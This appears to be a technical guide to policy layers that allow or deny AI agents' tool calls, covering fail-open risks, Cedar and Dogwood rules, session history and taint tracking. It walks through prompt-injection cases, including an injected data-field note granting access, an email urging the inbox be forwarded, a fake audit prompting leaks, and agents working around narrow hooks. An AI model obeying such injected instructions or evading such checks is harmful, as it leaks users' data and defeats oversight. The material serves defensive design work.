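A check fails closed if a call doesn't run when the check breaks, and fails open if the call runs anyway. Suppose a policy service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If it fails closed, the agent can't use its tools during that time. If it fails open, the service doesn't restrict the agent's calls during that time, and an attacker who can cause the outage can choose when it happens.

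Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can either block or allow calls when something goes wrong, depending on the problem. As of May 2026, it denied a call if it hit an unexpected error while evaluating the rules. But if nobody had loaded a policy, it allowed every call, and Microsoft warns that a dashboard could still show the agent as "governed." The toolkit can also consult outside policy engines when none of its own rules match. If all of those engines return errors, Microsoft's draft applies the default action, which is "allow" unless someone has changed it.

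The same draft has a similar problem with missing information, because it treats a condition on a missing field as false. A rule that denies payments above a limit would not apply to a call without an amount, and if no other rule matched, the default would let the call through. SecureAuth's *Access Policies* describes a safer approach. When a condition produces an error, the system skips the rule if it would allow the call, but still applies it if it would deny the call.

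AgentCore denies a request unless a rule permits it and no rule forbids it. AWS ends open sessions when someone adds or updates a rule about session history, because the recorded history may no longer fit the rules. AEGIS flags a call as suspicious if its arguments are too deeply nested or too numerous to read in full.

A hook that fails closed can block permitted calls. On Eisele's second attempt, his hook couldn't find the arguments in their documented location, so it blocked an edit to a permitted file. He noticed at once and fixed it. If the hook had failed open, the edit would have succeeded and he would have had no reason to look for the problem.

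For payments, deletions and outgoing messages, failing closed is clearly better. Failing open may be reasonable for harmless lookups, but not for file reads that affect later policy decisions. If the policy layer doesn't record that the agent read a confidential file during an outage, it may later allow an email that it should have denied.

A policy can also be set to log calls without blocking them. AWS offers this mode so that customers can see which calls a policy would allow or deny, but someone then has to remember to switch the policy to enforcement.

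### Finding every route to a side effect

Eisele's first hook missed the edits because he started from a tool. It is safer to start from the effect, such as "a message leaves the company," and list everything that can cause it. The list might include the mail tool, a calendar tool that sends invitations, a document tool that notifies people, another agent that can use any of these, and every tool that runs code. For each route, the list should record which check covers it, which credential it uses and what happens if the check fails. If a route has no check, the developer can add one, remove the tool, withdraw the credential or block the connection.

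The list needs updating whenever the tools change. A policy that denies by default makes this less urgent, because a new tool won't run until someone writes a rule for it. Moving a policy to another harness also means making a new list. Palumbo and colleagues say that their rule about publishing code would need a new list of the tools that can edit or publish.

The policy layer logs only the calls that reach it, so its log can't show a route that bypasses it. Eisele found the gap by noticing in the agent's tool calls that the edits hadn't passed through his hook. For a fuller test, a developer can run ordinary tasks and compare the policy log with what changed, such as the files on disk or the messages in the mail server's records. Any change without a matching decision in the log took a route the policy layer doesn't cover.

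## Writing rules for a single call

The simplest rules are stateless, meaning they need no record of the session. Developers can write them as soon as they know which tools the agent has and what each one does.

### Sorting tools by effect

A tool's name doesn't always reveal its effect. A tool called `update_ticket` may also email the customer. It helps to list what each tool can read, change, send, spend or delete, and to write the first rules from that list. For an office agent with five tools, the result might be:

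| Effect | Tool | First rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `read_file` | Allow files in the project folder |
| Write | `save_file` | Allow files in the project's `drafts` folder |
| Send | `send_email` | Allow the addresses on the team list |
| Spend | `issue_refund` | Allow amounts below $200 |
| Delete | `delete_file` | None |

The agent can't delete anything because this policy denies by default, meaning the policy layer blocks every call that no rule allows. If the default were to allow, the developer would have to think of every dangerous call in advance. Default denial also makes mistakes easier to find, because somebody complains when a missing permission stops legitimate work, while a missing prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent does damage.

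The permissions still have to cover the work the agent is meant to do. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy layer on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. The policy let agents read certain records but gave them no permission to write. Direct attacks succeeded far less often, but the agents completed only 12.5% of harmless tasks, down from 53.1%. The researchers had described the effects of 199 tools for these tests, but they could not do this for a general shell command, so the policy layer denied it.

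Argument checks are easy to get slightly wrong. A check that an address ends in `example.org` accepts `eve@notexample.org`, and a check on the `to` field misses a recipient in `cc`. The path `/project/../payroll/salaries.csv` begins with the permitted folder but leads out of it, so the software should resolve the path before comparing it. A limit of $200 with no lower bound accepts a negative amount, which some payment systems might treat as a charge. If only a few values are valid, an exact list is safer than a pattern.

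### How Cedar combines rules

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's gateway uses Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids requests, and its first line can restrict the principal (who is asking), the action and the resource. In AgentCore, the principal can be the user whose identity token comes with the request, the action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway. Further conditions can refer to the call's arguments.

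Here is a short refund policy, with AgentCore's longer names abbreviated:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 200 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.order_age_days > 90 };
```

Cedar allows a call if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. With $P$ for the permits and $F$ for the forbids,

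$$\text{allow}(c) \iff \big(\exists\, p \in P:\ p(c)\big) \wedge \big(\forall f \in F:\ \neg f(c)\big).$$

Three calls to `issue_refund` come out as follows:

| Amount and age of order | Permit | Forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120, 30 days | Applies | Doesn't apply | Allow |
| $120, 120 days | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| $700, 30 days | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Deny |

No rule forbids the $700 refund. Cedar denies it because no rule permits it.

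The order of the rules makes no difference, as AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains. In a list where the first matching rule decides, moving a line can change the outcome. A security team using Cedar can add a forbid and know that no permit, present or future, will override it. (Permits can still combine in ways their writers didn't expect.)

The forbid in this example relies on the model to supply `order_age_days`, so if the model gives the wrong number, by mistake or because of an injected instruction, a refund on an old order goes through. A similar example from AWS also takes the order date from the tool call. The model supplies the amount too, but that matters less because the tool pays out the same figure that Cedar checked. It would be better for the policy layer to get the order date from the shop's database. Sankar and colleagues do this in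 LEANGUARD, which reads the current records before each decision.

LEANGUARD also has a third type of rule, a requirement, which must hold in addition to a permit. For example, a requirement can be that the customer has confirmed an exchange. LEANGUARD denies the call if the data that a relevant rule needs is missing or malformed.

AgentCore can also use Cedar to hide tools. When the agent asks for the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would deny whatever the arguments. This mostly saves the agent from wasted attempts, since the gateway would deny those calls anyway. AWS argues that the model can't try to call a tool it doesn't know exists, although it might still guess a name or find one in a document.

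### Permissions for one task

A fixed list of permissions has to cover every job the agent might do, so it allows too much for any particular job. Sinha and Zaharia's *Permission isn't purpose* gives the example of an agent that checks data quality. It can read tables, post summaries to a dashboard, and grant people access to tables, a permission it needs for other jobs. A user asks it to check the customers table. One field in the table contains a fake system note with an instruction to give an outside "auditor" access, and the agent follows it. The grant passes an identity check because the agent's credentials permit it.

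*Omnigent's* intent-based authorization adds a second check. As Zaharia and colleagues first described it, the policy stores the user's initial request and compares every later tool call with it. In the data-quality example, each tool has an explicit decision for the session. Omnigent allows the read, pauses the dashboard post for approval, and denies the grant.

A model can write the list of decisions. The user describes the purpose in plain language, the agent drafts the policy, and a person approves it. For agents that run unattended, the owner fixes the policy in advance. If the user later decides that an analyst should have access, a person has to approve the change. Sinha and Zaharia don't let the agent set its own intent while it runs, because an injected instruction could cause it to declare a broad one.

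Microsoft's *Intent-Based Authorization* describes a variant in which the agent declares a plan and the toolkit checks whether the agent's actions depart from the approved plan. This is safest if the agent declares the plan before reading anything an attacker could have written.

In either design, the intent should only take permissions away. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) makes this a formal condition, so a mistaken reading of the user's request can't give the agent more access than its standing policy allows. But a list of tools doesn't control what data the agent sends through them. The data-quality agent could still put customers' details into its dashboard summary, and the person approving the post would have to notice.

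### Progent and ActGov

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also restricts a tool call's arguments to fit the task. A language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules that allow particular calls. Fixed code checks each call against the rules, applying those that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack, so the model proposes also allowing tools to read email, look up the user's Slack name and post there. Once the agent has found the Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an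 outsider.

Before any update takes effect, Progent compares the old policy $P$ with the proposed policy $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that $P$ allows, the update is a narrowing when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this for all possible arguments. Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats every other update as an expansion, which needs approval. Limiting the Slack recipient is a narrowing. Adding the Slack tool or permission to email the outsider is an expansion.

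The solver checks whether an update adds permissions, but not whether the task needs them. In the example, one expansion comes from Alice's email and the other from an attacker's, and the approver has to tell them apart. Approvals were rare in the tests, where only 6% of updates were expansions. However, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in their main experiments. The low attack success rate there (1.0% on one benchmark) is therefore evidence that the model wrote good policies, but little evidence that the solver helps. An attacker who fools the model could also get it to narrow the policy until the user's task becomes impossible, since narrowing needs no approval.

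In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts the general rules before deployment. A solver checks them against a set of safety conditions, an administrator reviews them, and they stay fixed while the agent runs. For each task, ActGov derives the minimum set of tools and resources from the user's original request. Ordinary code labels each proposed call by whether it sends something out, deletes something or changes something. One rule then denies any outgoing action if the task doesn't call for one, and another does the same for deletions.

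Establishing other facts requires a model. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number won't be in the request, so a model has to classify where it came from, choosing from a short list that includes "trusted task artifact" and "untrusted injected content." Fixed rules then determine how the call is handled. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) similarly has a model answer five multiple-choice questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the arguments, and uses a fixed list of rules to turn the answers into a decision.

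This limits what the model can get wrong, but a misclassification can still let a harmful payment through. If the model labels an attacker's account number as part of the task, the fixed rules will treat it as legitimate.

ActGov can handle a target that the agent finds partway through a task, such as the account number in the bill. One of its rules escalates the call unless the target fits what the agent found in earlier permitted steps. ActGov does much less well on unfamiliar kinds of work. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on one benchmark to another, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of the harmless tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for the second benchmark.

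### What to tell the agent after a denial

When the policy layer denies a call, it can end the run, involve the user, or return a message to the agent. By default, Progent returns a message that gives the reason for the denial, suggests other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original task.

*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that also identifies the argument that failed and shows the agent the condition's code. The paper gives two situations in which this may help. In the first, a faulty rule blocks one legitimate way of doing the task but leaves another open. In the second, an injected instruction has diverted the agent, and the denial may bring it back to the user's request. Ma and colleagues illustrate the second with an agent that is supposed to refund $1,500 to Bob but tries to pay an attacker. After a warning that the user's request doesn't support the arguments, the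 agent pays Bob.

Sankar and colleagues tested five small Qwen models on τ²-Bench, comparing a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the fuller message, the agents repeated blocked calls less often, and the number of actions they recovered after a denial rose from 34 to 48. Average task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, compared with 72.7% for agents with no policy layer. Four of the five models improved, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, so chance could explain some of these differences.

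A useful denial message includes the next permitted step. In an airline case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent tried again without asking the customer, and the policy layer blocked the call because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent apologized and transferred the customer to a human. If the denial message had included an instruction to ask for a new confirmation, the agent might have completed the booking.

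A message can't help the agent if the rules block every way forward. *NOMOS* also describes a retail policy that blocked tools until the agent had authenticated the customer, but the blocked tools included the two it needed to do so. The fix was to exempt those two tools.

Sometimes the agent should stop instead of looking for another way. When FORGE blocks an email that untrusted text may have influenced, it tells the agent not to send email to external addresses. Palumbo and colleagues intend this to make the agent stop or change course without retrying. An explanation of why a call was blocked should never count as permission for a new one. In *Environment Steering* (2026), the agent may retry with corrected arguments, but the software checks the new call by the same fixed procedure.

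A precise reason can also help an agent get around a badly written rule, such as the hook that looks only for the string `rm -rf`. Fixing the rule and limiting the number of attempts makes more sense than withholding the reason, which would make honest mistakes harder to correct and still let the agent find a way around the rule by trial and error. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model screens actions, tells the agent to find a safer approach after a block. It escalates to the developer after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, according to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*.

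### Identical calls that need different decisions

Suppose an agent asks for a $700 refund, learns that refunds must be below $200, and requests four refunds of $175. Each of the four requests satisfies the policy. A Cedar rule can't store anything between calls, so it can't take earlier refunds into account unless other software keeps the total and supplies it with each request.

The same limitation affects calls that involve no amount. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that pushes its work to GitHub with `git push origin main`. In one session, the agent has just written a feature for an engineer, and the push is routine. In another, it has downloaded an untrusted web page that may contain an injected instruction, and the push could be carrying out the attacker's instruction. The user, tool and arguments are the same in both sessions, so a stateless rule has to allow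 both pushes or deny both.

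## Writing rules that depend on earlier actions

To treat the two pushes differently, the policy layer needs a record of what the agent did before each one. This record can be small. For example, Omnigent comes with a Google Drive policy that, by default, lets an agent edit only documents it created in the current session, so the policy needs to store only a list of document identifiers.

### A policy as a function with memory

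Omnigent's server stores the state separately for each policy and each session, as Zaharia and colleagues explain, and passes it to the policy function with each new event. A simplified Drive policy, which returns a decision and the new state, might look like this:

```python
def drive_policy(state, event):
    if event.kind == "result" and event.tool == "create_document":
        return ALLOW, state | {event.output["id"]}
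    if event.kind == "call" and event.tool == "edit_document":
        decision = ALLOW if event.args["id"] in state else DENY
        return decision, state
    return ALLOW, state
```

Here `state` is a set of identifiers, which starts out empty. Four events show how it changes:

| Event | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent asks to edit `budget`, a document that already existed | { } | Deny | { } |
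| 2. `create_document` returns the identifier `notes` | { } | Allow | {`notes`} |
| 3. The agent asks to edit `notes` | {`notes`} | Allow | {`notes`} |
| 4. In a new session, the agent asks to edit `notes` | { } | Deny | { } |

The calls in events 3 and 4 are identical, and only the state differs. The identifier `notes` first appears in the tool's result, so the policy has to receive results as well as calls. The last line of the function allows everything the policy has no rule about. That is safe only if other policies cover those events, which they can do in Omnigent because a denial from any policy overrides approval from the others.

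### Security automata

Fred Schneider worked out the theory of such rules long before anyone applied them to language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before a step that would break the policy. He described the policies as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, a list of the events it accepts and the state each event leads to.

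His first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read." In the starting state, the automaton accepts every event, and reading a file moves it to the other state. There it accepts everything except sending, and no event leads back. If $\delta(s,e)$ is the set of states that event $e$ can lead to from state $s$, then

$$\text{the monitor allows } e \iff \delta(s,e)\neq\varnothing.$$

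Diagrams of states and arrows become impractical for larger policies, so Schneider also wrote automata as variables with conditional updates, much like the Python function above. He pointed out that several automata can run side by side, and that the monitor can reject a step if any of them rejects it. A team can therefore write one small policy for each concern.

Schneider's monitors end the program at the first violation, whereas a policy layer usually denies the call and lets the agent continue. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) notes that a monitor can also work this way, with the system requesting permission before each action and trying something else if the monitor denies it. The denial can become part of the history that later rules check. In one of AWS's examples, a denied balance lookup blocks money transfers for the next three minutes.

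The rule against sending after reading is stricter than most people would want, because it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. Whether a message reveals what is in a file depends on whether the message would have been different if the file had been different. A monitor observes only the run that happens, so it can't determine this. Schneider concluded that monitors can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, which will also block some harmless messages.

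### Things that must eventually happen

Suppose an agent must send a receipt whenever it charges a card. After the charge, the policy layer can deny every call except the one that sends the receipt, but it can't make the model write that call. If the agent ends its run, the customer gets no receipt. Similarly, in Schneider's example, the only thing a seller may do after taking a payment is deliver the service, but a seller who does nothing also complies.

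"This never happens" is a *safety property*, and "this eventually happens" is a *liveness property*. If a run breaks a safety property, there is a point in the run after which nothing can repair the damage. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ a run, $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ events and $\tau$ any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P.$$

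The receipt rule has no such point. However long the agent has delayed, it could still send the receipt with its next call, so the monitor never has a reason to stop it. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

Adding a deadline turns the receipt rule into a safety property, since nothing can undo the violation once ten minutes pass without a receipt. But the monitor still can't enforce it, because the ten minutes will pass even if it stops the agent. If the deadline is five further tool calls instead, the monitor can enforce it by refusing any other call once the limit is reached, though the customer may still get no receipt.

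Basin and colleagues make this precise by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One of their rules forbids logins for three units of time after a failed login. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins during that time. Their other rule, that a delivery must follow each request within three units of time, is unenforceable because it is broken by the passage of time, which the monitor can't prevent. For rules that a finite-state automaton can express, a program can determine whether enforcement is possible, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so checking large policies may take impractically long.

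The policy layer can block a violation if the event that would complete it is a tool call that goes through the check. It can only report a violation completed by the passage of time, a message from the user or the effect of a tool that has already run.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can change the sequence of actions. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) defines automata that can suppress actions or insert new ones, and calls those that can do both edit automata. An edit automaton could enforce the receipt rule by sending a standard receipt itself after each charge. It could also hold the charge until the agent asks to send the receipt, then run both. If the agent never asks, the charge never runs, so the rule still holds.

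Holding calls back is awkward with agents because the model usually needs the result of the charge, such as a confirmation number, before it can write the receipt. Whichever method the monitor uses, the mail server can fail just after the charge goes through, so the guarantee also depends on the tools.

Existing policy layers have some of these powers. Some can delay a call by pausing it, and Omnigent's policies can transform messages. AgentCore's rules about session history can only allow or deny a call.

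### Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language for rules about past events, in August 2026, and has since introduced the Dogwood Local Engine. AgentCore's gateway supports the language. Dogwood embeds Cedar, so every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and a call is still allowed only if at least one permit rule and no forbid rule applies to it. Dogwood adds a block marked `temporal` for conditions on the session's history.

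According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter evaluates these conditions first and puts the results in a field of the request. Cedar then makes the decision as usual.

The conditions are formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" means the formulas can refer to the order of events, and "metric" means they can include lengths of time, such as five minutes. "First-order" means they can contain variables, so a rule can require two events to concern the same account without naming it.

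Suppose the history consists of events $e_1,\dots,e_n$ at times $t_1,\dots,t_n$, where $e_n$ is the request being evaluated. $A$ and $B$ are descriptions that an event may match, and $w$ is the length of the time window.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly within w` $A$ | For some $i$ with $t_n-t_i\le w$, event $e_i$ matches $A$ |
| not $B$ `since within w` $A$ | For some $i$ with $t_n-t_i\le w$, event $e_i$ matches $A$ and no event after it matches $B$ |
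| `count` | The number of events in the window that match $A$ |
| `sum` | The total of a chosen field, such as an amount, over those events |

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses the second condition to let an agent transfer money only if it confirmed the account balance in the last five minutes and nothing has invalidated the confirmation since. The same operator can limit an approval to one use. Rules can also count earlier actions to enforce rate limits and sum amounts to enforce budgets, though concurrent calls complicate both.

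### Four kinds of rule for a banking agent

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) applies Dogwood to a fictional agent that helps advisors at a private bank. The agent can look up a client's profile, load a portfolio, fetch market prices, trade securities and rebalance portfolios.

Some of the bank's rules require the agent to read the client's profile, then load the portfolio, and only then rebalance it. Two permits enforce this order. One allows the agent to load a portfolio if a profile lookup finished in the last five minutes, and the other allows it to rebalance if a portfolio finished loading in the last five minutes. The agent can't skip a step, but the two windows add up, so the profile may be almost ten minutes old when the agent rebalances.

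If a rule requires an earlier step to have succeeded, it should check the step's output as well as whether the step ran. In a deployment example from AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, the tests must pass before the agent deploys its code, but the condition described is only that the agent called the test tool earlier in the session. That condition would hold even if the tool reported ten failed tests. AWS does check the output in an example about selling shares, where the approval tool must have returned `approved: true`.

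The bank also requires that a trade use a portfolio returned by the profile lookup. This kind of rule catches cases where the model makes up an identifier or gets one wrong. It protects less against prompt injection than AWS suggests, because an injected instruction can tell the agent to look up another client's profile first, after which that client's portfolio passes the check. To prevent this, the bank would also have to limit lookups to the client the advisor is working for.

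Freshness rules make a permission expire. The bank wants a market price no more than a minute old before each trade. The policy layer can measure only how long ago the tool answered, so a tool that returns cached prices could satisfy the rule with an old price. Under another of the bank's rules, the agent loses its permission to trade and rebalance if the advisor hasn't interacted with it for 15 minutes.

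With mutual exclusion, either of two actions may be acceptable but not both. AWS gives the example of an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. The bank's version forbids the agent to buy a security and then sell it at a loss in the same session, so it covers only one order of events. To cover both orders, as the insurance example requires, the developer needs one forbid that blocks a denial after an approval and another that blocks an approval after a denial.

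### One rule, traced

The following rule combines matching with freshness. It assumes that each client has one portfolio and that the profile lookup returns the portfolio's identifier. AgentCore's names are shortened here.

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"execute_trade", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h Action::"get_client_profile"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
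        output.portfolio_id: context.input.portfolio_id
    }
    && formerly within 1m Action::"get_market_price"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.symbol: context.input.symbol
    }
};
```

The word `response` restricts each condition to calls that finished successfully. The fields `output` and `input` refer to the recorded event, and `context.input` refers to the trade the agent is requesting now. AgentCore requires the `eventResource` line in every condition to tie the recorded event to the current request's gateway.

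The policy also needs plain permits for the two lookups. Without them, the gateway would deny the lookups by default, no response would enter the history, and the agent could never trade. In this trace, each tool answers within a second:

| Time | Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Trade ACME in portfolio 8821 | Deny | The history contains neither lookup |
| 10:00:05 | Look up the client's profile | Allow | Plain permit; the tool returns 8821 |
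| 10:00:20 | Get the price of ACME | Allow | Plain permit |
| 10:00:30 | Trade ACME in portfolio 8821 | Allow | The identifier matches, and the price is about 10 seconds old |
| 10:00:40 | Trade ACME in portfolio 3347 | Deny | No lookup returned 3347 |
| 10:00:50 | Trade ZENITH in portfolio 8821 | Deny | The agent has a price for ACME only |
| 10:02:00 | Trade ACME in portfolio 8821 | Deny | The price is about 100 seconds old |

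Both conditions have to be in the same permit. If the developer wrote them as two permits, meeting either condition would allow the trade, because Cedar needs only one matching permit. AWS's published rules for the bank contain this mistake. The developer could also write a separate forbid for each condition, which would block the trade when that condition fails.

### Where a session starts and ends

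The rule above depends on which events belong to the session. In AgentCore, the application that calls the gateway chooses a session identifier and sends it with every request. The first request with a new identifier creates the session, which expires after 24 hours without activity. Nobody can close it earlier. If a policy contains conditions on history, the gateway rejects any request that has no identifier and returns an error.

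AgentCore ties each session to the caller's authenticated identity, so two users who send the same identifier get separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who sends that identifier shares one history, so one person's lookup could satisfy a rule applied to another person's call. When a request passes through several AgentCore components, the identifier travels in a signed token that the agent's code can't alter.

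AWS recommends one session per conversation. A session per task suits a fixed workflow, while a session per user lets rules apply across all of that person's conversations. A new session for every request leaves no history to check, so it effectively disables the rules. Long sessions could also slow down an agent that makes many calls in parallel, because AgentCore handles only one authorization request at a time in each session.

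Starting a new policy session empties the history that these rules check. If a rule requires an earlier event, such as a profile lookup, calls are denied until the agent repeats it. A rule that forbids something because of an earlier event no longer applies. AWS gives the example of a healthcare agent that may not contact outside services after reading a patient's chart. If the application starts a new policy session mid-conversation, the ban is lifted while the chart is still in the model's context. The harness should therefore start a new policy session only when it also clears the context.

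### Requests, responses and errors

AgentCore records three kinds of event. A *request* is a call that the policy allowed, a *response* is a call that the tool completed successfully, and an *error* is a call that the policy denied or the tool failed to complete. Only responses include the tool's output.

A rule that requires an earlier action, such as a lookup, should normally match the tool's response rather than the call, because an allowed call can still fail. Whether a rule matches calls or responses also affects when an approval expires. In the airline case, where a failed booking attempt used up the customer's confirmation, a rule that matched only completed bookings would have left the confirmation valid for another try.

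A rule that forbids a call because of an earlier one is usually safer if it matches the earlier call's request rather than its response, because the agent may start another call while the tool is still working on the earlier one. AWS's rules for mutual exclusion match requests for this reason. But if the rule looks for earlier calls to the same tool as the current call, the current request is already in the history. A rule that forbids a trade after any trade request in the last minute would forbid every trade. AWS avoids this by matching responses, but that lets two simultaneous trades through. A stricter rule could count the trade requests in the last minute, including the current one, and forbid the trade if there is more than one.

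A tool call can take effect even when it ends in an error. For example, a payment can go through just before the tool's connection times out, and the history may then contain only an error. A rule that checks the history for responses would miss the payment.

Timing can also cause needless denials. AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes, so AWS advises developers to wait for one step to finish before starting another that depends on it. If an agent requests a price and a trade in the same batch, the gateway may check the trade before the price is in the history.

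### Keeping history and changing rules

AgentCore looks back 24 hours at most and deletes older events. It also limits a policy engine to 25 rules with conditions on past events, and each rule to three temporal operators. A rule such as "refund each order only once" has to hold for much longer than a day, so it belongs in the shop's own database.

Omnigent's stored variables can hold less data than an event log. The Drive policy keeps only identifiers, so it uses little memory and exposes little if someone steals the record. An event log contains the arguments and outputs of many calls, which may include account numbers or medical details, but a team can use it to answer questions that nobody thought of when the session began. For example, a new rule about documents the agent read couldn't rely on the Drive policy's list, which covers only documents the agent created.

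If someone changes a rule that depends on earlier actions and AgentCore ends the open sessions, the next request in each session fails with a conflict error. The application then has to start a new session with an empty history, which lifts every ban that came from earlier events. An application that automatically retries under a new session identifier should first clear the model's context or ask a person whether the agent may continue.

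A policy layer could instead let open sessions finish under the old rules. This avoids interrupting work, but an urgent fix would not apply to the sessions that already have the problem. The layer could also move open sessions to the new rules and keep their history, provided the record contains everything the new rules need.

### What history costs

Rules about earlier actions depend on a reliable record of those actions. According to InfoQ, anyone who runs Dogwood outside AgentCore has to provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for tools and fields, durable storage, and strict separation between customers. An attacker who can set the clock back can make an old price look current, and if the storage loses an hour of events, the rules are applied as if nothing happened in that hour. AWS released its reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not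 for authorizing calls in production.

Evaluation can also slow down as the log grows. The Drive policy avoids this because checking whether an identifier is in a set takes about the same time after ten events as after ten thousand.

The most serious drawback of conditions on history is the loss of Cedar's automated analysis. Because a Cedar decision depends only on the request and the policy, a solver can check every possible request at once, for example to find out whether a rule change would allow any call that the old policy denied. With conditions on history, the solver would also have to consider every possible sequence of earlier events. Cedar's tools don't support such conditions, and the AWS team gave this as its reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. To reproduce a decision, auditors also need the session's history as it was when the decision was made.

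Teams can keep part of this benefit by writing their firmest prohibitions as plain Cedar forbid rules, which block a call regardless of what happened earlier in the session. They can analyze these rules separately and use conditions on session history only for decisions that depend on it.

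## Restricting actions by what the session has read

Fred Schneider's rule against sending after reading is too strict for most agents, and a more practical rule depends on what the agent has read. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) note that network access is appropriate for a weather query but unsafe once the agent has read sensitive local data. The request to the weather service could then contain a password in place of a city name.

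### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Stealing data through prompt injection takes three ingredients, which Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists:

1. The agent has access to private data.
2. It is exposed to untrusted content, meaning that an attacker's text or images can reach the model by some route.
3. It can communicate with the outside in a way that an attacker could use to steal data.

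To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to have access to private data, read untrusted content that can carry the attacker's instructions, and have a way to send data outside. Developers can easily overlook a channel to the outside. An agent that loads an image from a web address, or only shows the user a link to click, can put stolen data in the address. A single tool server can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server let an agent read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it found.

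Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

These conditions are broader than Willison's because they also cover an injected instruction to wipe a production database, which involves no theft. If a task needs all three properties and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, Meta requires supervision by a person or through another reliable check.

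An email assistant has all three by default. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or run it in a test environment without real data, which removes B. They could also restrict C by limiting new emails to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. Restricting C seems the most practical, since an assistant that can't read mail from strangers, or any real mail at all, isn't much use.

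A developer can apply either list before the session starts by leaving out tools. A policy layer that tracks session state can instead give the agent every tool and block one only after the agent has used the others. Meta allows a version of this in which an agent browses the internet first, then makes a one-way switch to internal systems and loses its ability to communicate. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes, and that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

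### Taint labels and the Bell-LaPadula rules

To apply such rules, the policy layer must track which data is untrusted or confidential. It does this with taint labels, which carry over to anything derived from the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data.

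If an agent combines $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both are. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the sets of permitted readers, the readers of the result are

$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y.$$

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The policy layer can then allow a message only if every recipient may read its contents, and allow a consequential action only if the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted. Data gets its first label from the tool that returns it. For instance, a web search returns public, untrusted data, while a search of a company database returns confidential, trusted data. If someone labels a source wrongly, every later check on its data uses the wrong label.

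David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked out rules for confidentiality in the early 1970s, for the US military. Their model puts files in order from unclassified to top secret and gives each user or program a clearance $c$. For a file at level $\ell$, the two main rules are:

- **No read up**: reading requires $\ell \le c$.
- **No write down**: writing requires $\ell \ge c$.

Without the rule against writing down, a program with top-secret clearance could copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one, and anyone could then read the copy without breaking the rule against reading up.

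Palumbo and colleagues tested both rules against the fake compliance audit that had fooled GPT-4.1-mini. With top-secret clearance, the agent read the merger plans, but FORGE blocked all nine of its attempts to email outsiders. With only secret clearance, it never found the plans because FORGE blocked its requests to list top-secret files. The lower clearance also slightly delayed the harmless task, because in every trial the agent first asked for the top-secret list and had to try again at a lower level.

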